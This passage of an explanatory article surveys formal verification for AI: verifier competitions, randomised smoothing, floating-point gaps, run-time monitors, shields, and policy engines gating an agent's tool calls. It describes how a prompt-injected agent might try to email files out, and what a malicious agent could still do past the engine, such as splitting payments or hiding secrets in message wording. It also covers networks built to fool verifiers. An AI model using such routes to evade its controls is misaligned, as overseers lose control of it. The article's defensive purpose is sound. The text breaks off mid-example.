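| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Classifying malware | 0.1 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| Generating road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 100% |
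| Classifying small images (CORA) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |

Tools for verifying the ACAS Xu networks have improved rapidly. Three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including types of problem on which Reluplex had spent days. The largest road-image network is far larger than the CIFAR-100 networks, but it has only five inputs.

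"Solved" doesn't mean "robust", as the CORA row shows. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, left out images that a simpler method could already verify, so 64.5% is not the share of all CIFAR-100 images that the tool could handle.

Another tool, NNV, reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools' answers conflict on at least 19. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance for rounding in counterexamples, they counted 19 NNV results across the main track as wrong. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and probably used it here.

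The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer units undecided than if every pixel could change.

### What has been verified of transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound. Their *attention* layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing the state of every unit no longer makes the formulas linear.

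VNN-COMP's transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Each has two or three layers and three attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. Their designers deliberately kept them small and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The property to be verified allows each colour value to change by one brightness step out of 255. A language model with seven billion parameters would be about 100,000 times as large.

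The sentence classifiers in the table are also much smaller than language models. They detect whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human, or whether a medical question could lead to harmful advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. To write the specification, the benchmark's developers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them to numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

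The competition includes no robustness proof for a language model of practical size. A system that contains a language model needs other protection, such as a run-time monitor that checks the model's outputs.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also make the proof easier by changing the training. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example, while *certified training* reduces an upper bound on the error throughout a region around the example. For the tiny network above, this would be like lowering the interval bound of 4 instead of the output at one point. The resulting weights tend to keep the bounds tight and leave few units undecided.

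Developers often use plain intervals for this, even though they give looser bounds than linear relaxation, because intervals are quick to compute and easy to optimise. But many accurate networks have loose interval bounds, so training steers away from those networks and produces one that is less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, *randomised smoothing*, works with networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It builds a new classifier from an existing network. To classify an image, the new classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

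Suppose the most common label has probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other label has probability at most p_B. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within this distance of the image:

```
R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B))
```

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

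The simpler formula comes from the worst case, a network whose boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the label's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The label keeps its majority until d reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), where this probability falls to one half. In any other network with the same p_A, a change of the same size lowers the probability by no more than this.

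For example, if σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the label is safe within a distance of 1.16.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, then p_A is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 1.15. The formula is a theorem, but each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. Certifying a million images this way could therefore produce as many as 1,000 false certificates.

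Unlike the smoothing certificate, a proof by bounds has no error rate, provided the verifier is sound. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for every answer.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and has a guarantee for. The table gives some of the strongest results published up to 2024, along with Cohen's original result. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported the certified-training figures in 2024. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported the second smoothing result in 2022, after adding an image-generating model that removes the noise before classification.

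| Method | Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every value | About 80% | About 63% |
| Certified training, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | About 53% | About 35% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | Total distance of 0.5 | About 67% | About 49% |
| Smoothing with noise removal, 2022 | ImageNet | Total distance of 0.5 | About 83% | About 71% |

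Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy, so even a guarantee against changes of 2/255 greatly reduces accuracy. The higher ImageNet figures are not directly comparable because they use a limit on the total distance rather than on the change to each value. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values changes each value by only a third of a brightness step.

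### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

These proofs have a gap like the one in Bentley's proof of binary search. They usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of operations can then change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so:

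```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

Rounding can invalidate a result in two places. One is the verifier, which also uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that the problem was real by efficiently finding inputs that violated guarantees from two verifiers.

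The other place is the computer that runs the finished network. Its output may fall outside a verifier's bounds even when those bounds are correct for exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above could serve as the detector. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

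An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, so the main danger is a network from an untrusted supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding probably matters only when two labels have almost equal scores. VNN-COMP's organisers saw this happen in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another.

The 2026 rules deal with this by running every counterexample in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses the required output by less than 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule settles borderline cases for every implementation.

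Several remedies exist, and each covers only part of the problem:

- **Rounding outwards.** The verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so its own errors can only make the bounds looser. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor.
- **Adding a margin for the deployed network.** In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For the three terms above, this margin is about 36, so a verifier that included it would refuse to rely on a difference of 1. But margins accumulate through the layers and make some true properties unprovable. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks are much harder to compute.
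- **Producing proofs that another program can check.** VNN-COMP's organisers hope to require these eventually. They would expose errors in the verifier but would not show that the deployed network computes what the proof describes.
- **Using integers.** Some networks store their weights and intermediate values as small integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so the proof and the computer can agree exactly, as long as someone also proves that no sum overflows.

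## Enclosing a learned component in verified software

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network behaves well may still be able to limit the damage it can do. They pick a specific harm, such as hitting an obstacle, and prove that the conventional software around the network prevents it, whatever the network outputs. Such a proof doesn't depend on the network's size and remains valid after retraining. seL4's proofs similarly hold whatever the programs running on the kernel do.

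### Handing control to a simpler controller

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor checks a controller's commands while the system is running and replaces any that could lead to harm. In the most common version, the *Simplex architecture*, the monitor switches to a simple backup controller. The monitor and the backup need proofs, but the main controller doesn't, so it can be a neural network or even a person.

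*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor must keep the car in states from which the backup can still stop it safely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time, so the monitor has to act earlier.

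### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a stationary obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes slow it by at least b = 5 m/s², its engine can accelerate it by at most a = 2 m/s², and the monitor runs every T = 0.1 seconds. The vehicle needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b).

If the monitor waited until d equalled the stopping distance, the vehicle would move too close before the brakes came on. The rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) is to predict the state one time step ahead. A cautious monitor can assume that the learned controller will accelerate as hard as possible:

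```
if    d ≥ (v × T + a × T²/2) + (v + a × T)²/(2b)
then  let the learned controller act for the next 0.1 s
else  brake fully
```

The first bracket is the distance covered during the step, and the last term is the stopping distance from the new speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, and the monitor brakes if the obstacle is closer than 42.81 metres.

| Time | Distance | Speed | Distance required | Decision |
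|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 43.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 42.81 m | The learned controller keeps control, and accelerates |
| 0.1 s | 40.99 m | 20.2 m/s | 43.65 m | Brake |
| About 4 s later | 0.19 m | 0 m/s | – | – |

The proof has two cases. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, the test guarantees that the invariant will hold after the step. If the monitor brakes, the distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds.

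Once the vehicle slows to about 1.2 m/s, the test passes again. The learned controller could then accelerate until the monitor brakes again, and the cycle could repeat. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out equipment. A designer can prevent it by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition holds.

The proof assumes that the brakes can slow the vehicle at 5 m/s². If a wet road halves that to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle in the table hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The designer could assume 2.5 m/s² from the start, but the monitor would then take over 84 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) restrict the learned component less by switching between several backup controllers and calculating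 the safe region for the current conditions.

The proof also depends on d. If a second neural network detects the obstacles, the monitor cannot protect against one that the network misses. A rangefinder with a known maximum error is easier to rely on, because the monitor can subtract that error from every reading.

A complicated vehicle may have no simple formula for its safe states, but the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at rest. The F-16's system compares its projected recovery path with a map of the terrain. Longer simulations are more sensitive to errors in the model. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that run-time checks can replace the proof about the backup controller, so the backup can be a neural network too.

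People may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. One F-16 pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A vehicle may also avoid every collision but never reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such monitors check for immediate dangers, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

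### Shields for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may do something dangerous before it learns not to. A *shield* blocks unsafe actions during training and afterwards.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank efficiently. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while a valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

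The shield has to account for those three seconds. Opening the valve could raise the level by 6 litres, so the shield forbids it above 93 litres. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. Within these limits, the program can do whatever saves the most energy.

Software can compute the shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment:

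1. Combine the safety rules with a model of the environment. For the tank, this gives 602 states.
2. Remove every state that breaks a rule.
3. Remove every state from which the environment could force the program into a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

This works only if the model includes everything the real environment can do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow. The system must also have a safe action in every state it can reach. Step 3 ensures this, unless it removes the starting state, in which case no shield exists.

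A shield can either give the program a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the program has chosen it. If the shield replaces actions, the program may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, but for small grid worlds that are themselves programs. For a road or a hospital, someone has to write and justify the model.

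### HACMS: containing a compromised camera

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested enclosure on real aircraft from 2012 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. The untrusted component was conventional camera software, but an image-recognition network could take its place.

The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls its movements, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe how the software changed in three phases:

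1. Engineers put the mission computer's existing software, 87,000 lines of C++ and a copy of Linux, in a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them divide the software up later.
2. They rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors, and added new components to authenticate commands. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine.
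3. They rewrote part of the flight computer's software in Ivory. It still ran on VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work. A "red team" of professional attackers tested the helicopter before and after:

| Test | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | The standard helicopter | Broke in within an hour, and could have crashed or diverted it |
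| Rebuilt software | Six weeks, with the source code and design documents | Found no way in |
| Rebuilt software | Full control of the camera's virtual machine | Could not get out of it |
| Rebuilt software, in flight | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

The flight test took place in February 2017 with a person on board. In its final report, the red team said it found no memory corruption or isolation breaches in the formally verified components. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", which is weaker than saying that nobody could hack them.

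DARPA's *HACMS* goes further and describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition, which is more than the proofs established. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the link between the kernel's theorems and the security argument for the whole aircraft was informal. The proof about the program that set up the partitions covered a model of the program, not its code.

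Isolation also would not stop an attacker in the camera's virtual machine from sending false data to the mission software. The software checked the data before using it, but a plausible but wrong position might pass those checks. The security requirements allowed an authorised operator to give any command, even one that would crash the helicopter, so they offered no protection against someone who had stolen an operator's identity.

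The approach has since moved closer to autonomous software. Collins Aerospace (2025) took its software for coordinating several drones and ran it unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, where it completed a simulated surveillance mission.

### Controlling an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts by making *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs to send an email, change a file or make a payment. A *policy engine* can decide whether to allow each one. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is a language and engine for such decisions. For example, this policy lets an assistant send email only within its own company, and never with a confidential attachment:

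```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant",
        action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when   { context.recipientDomain == "example.com" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when   { context.attachmentIsConfidential };
```

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that the model refuses every request that no rule permits, and that a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. The proofs apply only to the model. Customers use a separate engine, written in Rust for speed, and the evidence that it behaves the same way comes from testing. The developers generate random policies and requests and compare the engine's answers with the model's. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had uncovered four bugs and testing another 21.

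The engine can block a request without determining why the agent made it. If a malicious web page causes the assistant to try to email a file to a stranger, the engine blocks the email because the address is outside the company.

The engine is useful only if the agent can't go round it. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, list three things to prove about a system with untrusted components. Applied to an agent, they are:

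- **The system starts correctly.** The agent has a channel to the policy engine, but no network connection, passwords or access keys of its own.
- **The trusted parts work.** These include the policy engine and the code that describes each request to it. If that code reads only the first address in a list, the agent can add an outsider as the second.
- **The property holds even if the agent is malicious.** A verified kernel such as seL4 can provide the isolation this needs. An ordinary sandbox may work too, but without a proof.

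Even with all three proofs, the system can enforce only what the policy expresses:

| What the agent tries to do | Does the system stop it? |
|---|---|
| Email a file to an outside address | Yes, because no rule permits it |
| Open its own internet connection | Yes, if the kernel or sandbox works |
| Make 50 small payments, each within the limit | Only if the application gives the engine a running total |
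| Delete files through a tool that runs any command | No, if the policy permits that tool without restricting its commands |
| Send a colleague false figures or a harmful instruction | No, because the recipient is permitted and no rule defines "false" or "harmful" |
| Reveal a secret through the wording of a permitted message | No |

A second model added to judge the content of messages would be another unverified component. Narrower tools are often a better solution, because an agent can do much less harm with a tool that can only book a meeting room than with one that runs any command.

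Refusing a request can also be unsafe. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the engine refuses the deposit into another, the money is in neither account. As with a shield, the designer has to ensure that a safe action is always available, for example by combining the withdrawal and deposit into a single transfer.

### Verifying the code that runs the network

*Inference code* is the program that computes a network's output from its weights and an input. A mistake in this code can make the deployed network differ from the one tested or verified. For example, a language model should predict each word from earlier words only, but a mistake in the *mask* that hides later words can let the model use them.

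George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) describe TorchLean, which lets developers define, train, run and verify a network in Lean. It uses one mathematical definition of the network throughout, whereas other verifiers usually work on an exported copy that may differ from the original. It also records each array's dimensions in the array's type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes.

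| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Computing the gradients used in training | Proof, for supported operations and exact real numbers |
| Interval bounds on the network's output | Proof |
| 32-bit arithmetic, as defined in Lean | Proof that it matches a standard model of rounding, except for overflow and similar cases |
| The processor's own floating-point arithmetic | Assumption or testing |
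| Code for graphics processors | Assumption or testing |

The last two rows matter most in practice, because large networks run on graphics processors. Lean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic is far too slow to replace them. One stage of training a small controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with that model.

TorchLean's own verifier is also weaker than specialised tools. It proved 6 of 30 robustness problems for a network that recognises handwritten digits, while an external tool reported 13. TorchLean can use such a tool without trusting it, because Lean can check the bounds the tool produces. But for these 30 problems the checker used the processor's arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so even the 6 results depend on an assumption about that arithmetic.

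Full verification of inference code would guarantee that the computer evaluates the function defined by the weights, but not that the function is safe. If the weights encode a tendency to give dangerous advice, the verified code will reproduce that tendency exactly.

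## Specifying safe behaviour for a general AI system

To prove that a general AI system is safe, someone must first define "safe" formally. The seL4 team could describe the effect of every system call in logic, but nobody can yet define in logic what counts as a pedestrian in an image or a harmful reply from a chatbot. Better proof tools don't solve this problem, because they still need a formal statement to prove.

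### Why the method for kernels doesn't carry over

Formal verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists five challenges that arise when the system learns, with examples mainly from driving. The middle column of this table adds seL4 for comparison.

| Challenge | seL4 | A self-driving car |
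|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | User programs may do anything the hardware allows | Nobody can list every feature of rush-hour traffic that matters |
| Writing the specification | The effect of each system call | No definition of "human" for the part that recognises objects |
| Modelling the system | C code or a binary | A trained network, which may change as it meets new data |
| Automatic tools | Answer yes-or-no questions | Must also handle probabilities, and generate realistic test data |
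| Designing for proof | The team chose designs that made the proof easier | Training chooses the weights, and no theory explains how to combine learned and conventional parts |

The environment is hard to model. The seL4 proof can let user programs do anything because the kernel can protect itself against all of them. But if a model of traffic lets pedestrians do anything, one can always step out too close for the brakes to help, so the verifier will report a possible collision for every car that moves. A useful model has to assume something about how people behave, and that assumption may be wrong.

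Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of its learned parts. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write and doesn't refer to a neural network. The braking monitor in the previous section takes this approach. While driving, the car must also check the assumptions that the proof depends on, such as those about how well its sensors work.

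Safe behaviour for a general assistant can't be specified by a measurable quantity such as distance. Suppose an assistant correctly states the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The answer helps most people, but taking that dose could injure someone with a damaged liver. A healthy user and one with liver damage may type the same question, so no predicate on the question and answer can separate the two cases. The specification has to describe outcomes, which depend on facts about the user.

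*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses several ways round this problem. One is to require that the assistant never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs. Another is to use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a system optimising this number may reduce complaints without reducing harm. A third is to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences, and a learned specification is hard to inspect.

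### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose a family of methods that they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Such a system has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

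For the painkiller example, the world model would predict what different users do with an answer and how their bodies respond. The specification might limit the probability of serious injury to one in a million. The verifier can check each answer before the user sees it, so it doesn't need to analyse the network itself.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

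| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
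| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Fuzzing based on the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
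| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The methods of levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a formal proof |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to reach at least level 8. The machine-checked proofs in earlier sections reach level 9, but only for properties that people could already express formally. A designer can mix levels, for example by modelling a car's sensors more strictly than the people around the car.

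The guarantee also weakens if the world model may be wrong. Suppose the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Justifying the value of ε still takes data or judgement.

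### Letting AI write the system and its proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as people. In their proposal, an untrusted AI system would write each program together with a proof that it meets human requirements, so people would need to trust only the requirements and a small checker. Hardware would run only programs with an acceptable proof, so even a system much more intelligent than its owners could not break the rules.

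Ordinary code might be able to replace a trained network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analysed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. His team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition can be specified in one line, so the example shows how AI might find the program and the proof, but not how to write the requirement for a chatbot.

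### Disputes over modelling the world

Critics mostly accept that proofs about code are useful, but they doubt that anyone can prove what a system will do in the physical world. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that certifies, for each DNA sequence someone wants to make, that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Calculating that risk would require predicting what an unfamiliar virus does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

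Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. Explicit assumptions are an advantage because a regulator can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That argument is weaker, because a model accurate enough for one harmful plan to succeed may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan.

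Narrower properties avoid some of the difficulty. The same paper suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, people can write it down and existing tools could prove that the synthesiser's software respects it. The proof wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

Prediction requires data about the starting state, even with a perfect model. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Critics say such facts are hard to collect. In 2024, Google scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and propose to infer the missing facts from observations, allowing cautiously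 for uncertainty. The critics reply that this produces an estimate rather than a guarantee.

Part of the disagreement is over what "guarantee" means. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, says critics wrongly accuse the proposal of promising zero failures, since its specifications may allow a small probability of harm. He is right about the 2024 paper, but the complaint better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who use much stronger language. If the data are uncertain, so is any probability of harm calculated from them.

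People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of the paper's co-authors, asked how anyone would construct such a set or specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. As with pedestrians, it is hard to decide what the set should include. If it covers every reaction a person might have, almost any message could lead to harm, but if it leaves some out, a manipulative system might produce one of those.

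Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even if its safety is guaranteed, because the guarantee is relative to the world model, and a monitor can detect when the world stops matching the model. Another comment on the same post wrongly argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

The AI-written proofs of 2026 do little to answer these objections. Agents wrote SafeJIT's model of a Linux process, but the model contained mistakes even though a Linux process is an engineered object with published rules. Agents modelling biology or psychology would have no such rules to start from.

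### Disputes over timing, cost and checking

The 2026 proofs are more relevant to the objection that AI help will come too late. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI system could yet verify code well enough for their plan, but they expected rapid progress. They were right about proof writing, as xv6 and the 239 fuzz-test theorems show. They also worried that turning knowledge of the world into a formal model might require AGI. If so, a safety method that depended on such a model would become available only after the danger had arrived. The 2026 results don't settle whether AGI is needed for this, because people still chose what to prove.

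Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce verified software but argues that replacing general AI systems with such software would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that specifications and proof methods are reusable, so each new system should cost less to verify. Proof costs have fallen, which supports this reply for conventional software but doesn't show that verified software could do everything a language model does.

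A further objection is that the machine in use may differ from the one described in the proof. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check its proof, but can't easily check that every circuit matches the proof's description. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues say that certificates would require little trust between the parties, and they describe hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

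*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's research plan from May 2026, says that an outsider needs good reason to believe a proof concerns the system in question and not some other one, and it treats this problem as unsolved. The xv6 proof helps a little, because someone with access to the machine's storage could compare its contents with the bytes the proof covers. That person would still have to trust the processor, and a remote user would have to trust the operator.

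### What Safeguarded AI has funded

That plan is part of Safeguarded AI, the largest practical test of these ideas covered here. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the £59 million programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and it is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs against a safety specification. It hoped that success would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

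The programme has changed considerably since then:

| Strand | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded to cover software and hardware verification, and fully funded |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop AI for the gatekeeper | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
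| Applications | Gatekeepers for physical systems, starting with nine research teams | Second phase cancelled; eight cybersecurity projects funded with £22 million |

Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Four or five successive AI models had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought commercial development would soon supply most of the abilities he had planned to fund. He also thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant.

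The applications strand changed for a different reason. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, and this turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society harder to attack.

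The cybersecurity teams use AI to build important software components with machine-checked proofs of security. According to ARIA's funding page, they work in eight-week rounds, after which a separate red team attacks each verified system. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. This work moves the programme towards problems for which people can write specifications, as DARPA did with HACMS.

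The tools strand stays closer to the original aim. Ammann wants the tools to express specifications such as a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and to support *neural certificates*, learned functions that make a proof about a controller easier to check. For example, the function might assign each state of a power grid a number that falls at every step until the grid is stable. Training can find a suitable function, and a separate checker then confirms that the number always falls.

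Finished results are still scarce. ARIA says it is building and testing the toolkit. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This work may be useful, but ARIA does not present it as a proof that an AI system is safe. The eight cybersecurity projects will test AI-written proofs better, but they will do little to show whether anyone can specify "harmless".

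### Proofs that use a network's internals

Researchers can try to understand the network itself instead of modelling the world. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's weights produce its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such explanations to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy.

The network is a very small transformer that reads K numbers and outputs the largest. It has one attention layer and none of the other processing layers that language models use. Attention determines how much each number influences the answer, so a plausible explanation is that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output.

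A simplified example shows how an explanation shortens a proof. Suppose the network reads four digits. Running it on every possible list takes 10,000 runs and gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof compares only pairs of digits, to see how much more attention the larger one receives. This takes 100 comparisons. Suppose they show that:

- the largest digit gets at least 90% of the attention if no other digit in the list is exactly one below it, and at least 60% otherwise
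- full attention on the largest digit gives the right answer a lead of 10 points, while full attention elsewhere could put it 20 points behind

```
at least 90% attention:   0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 20 =  7    the answer must be right
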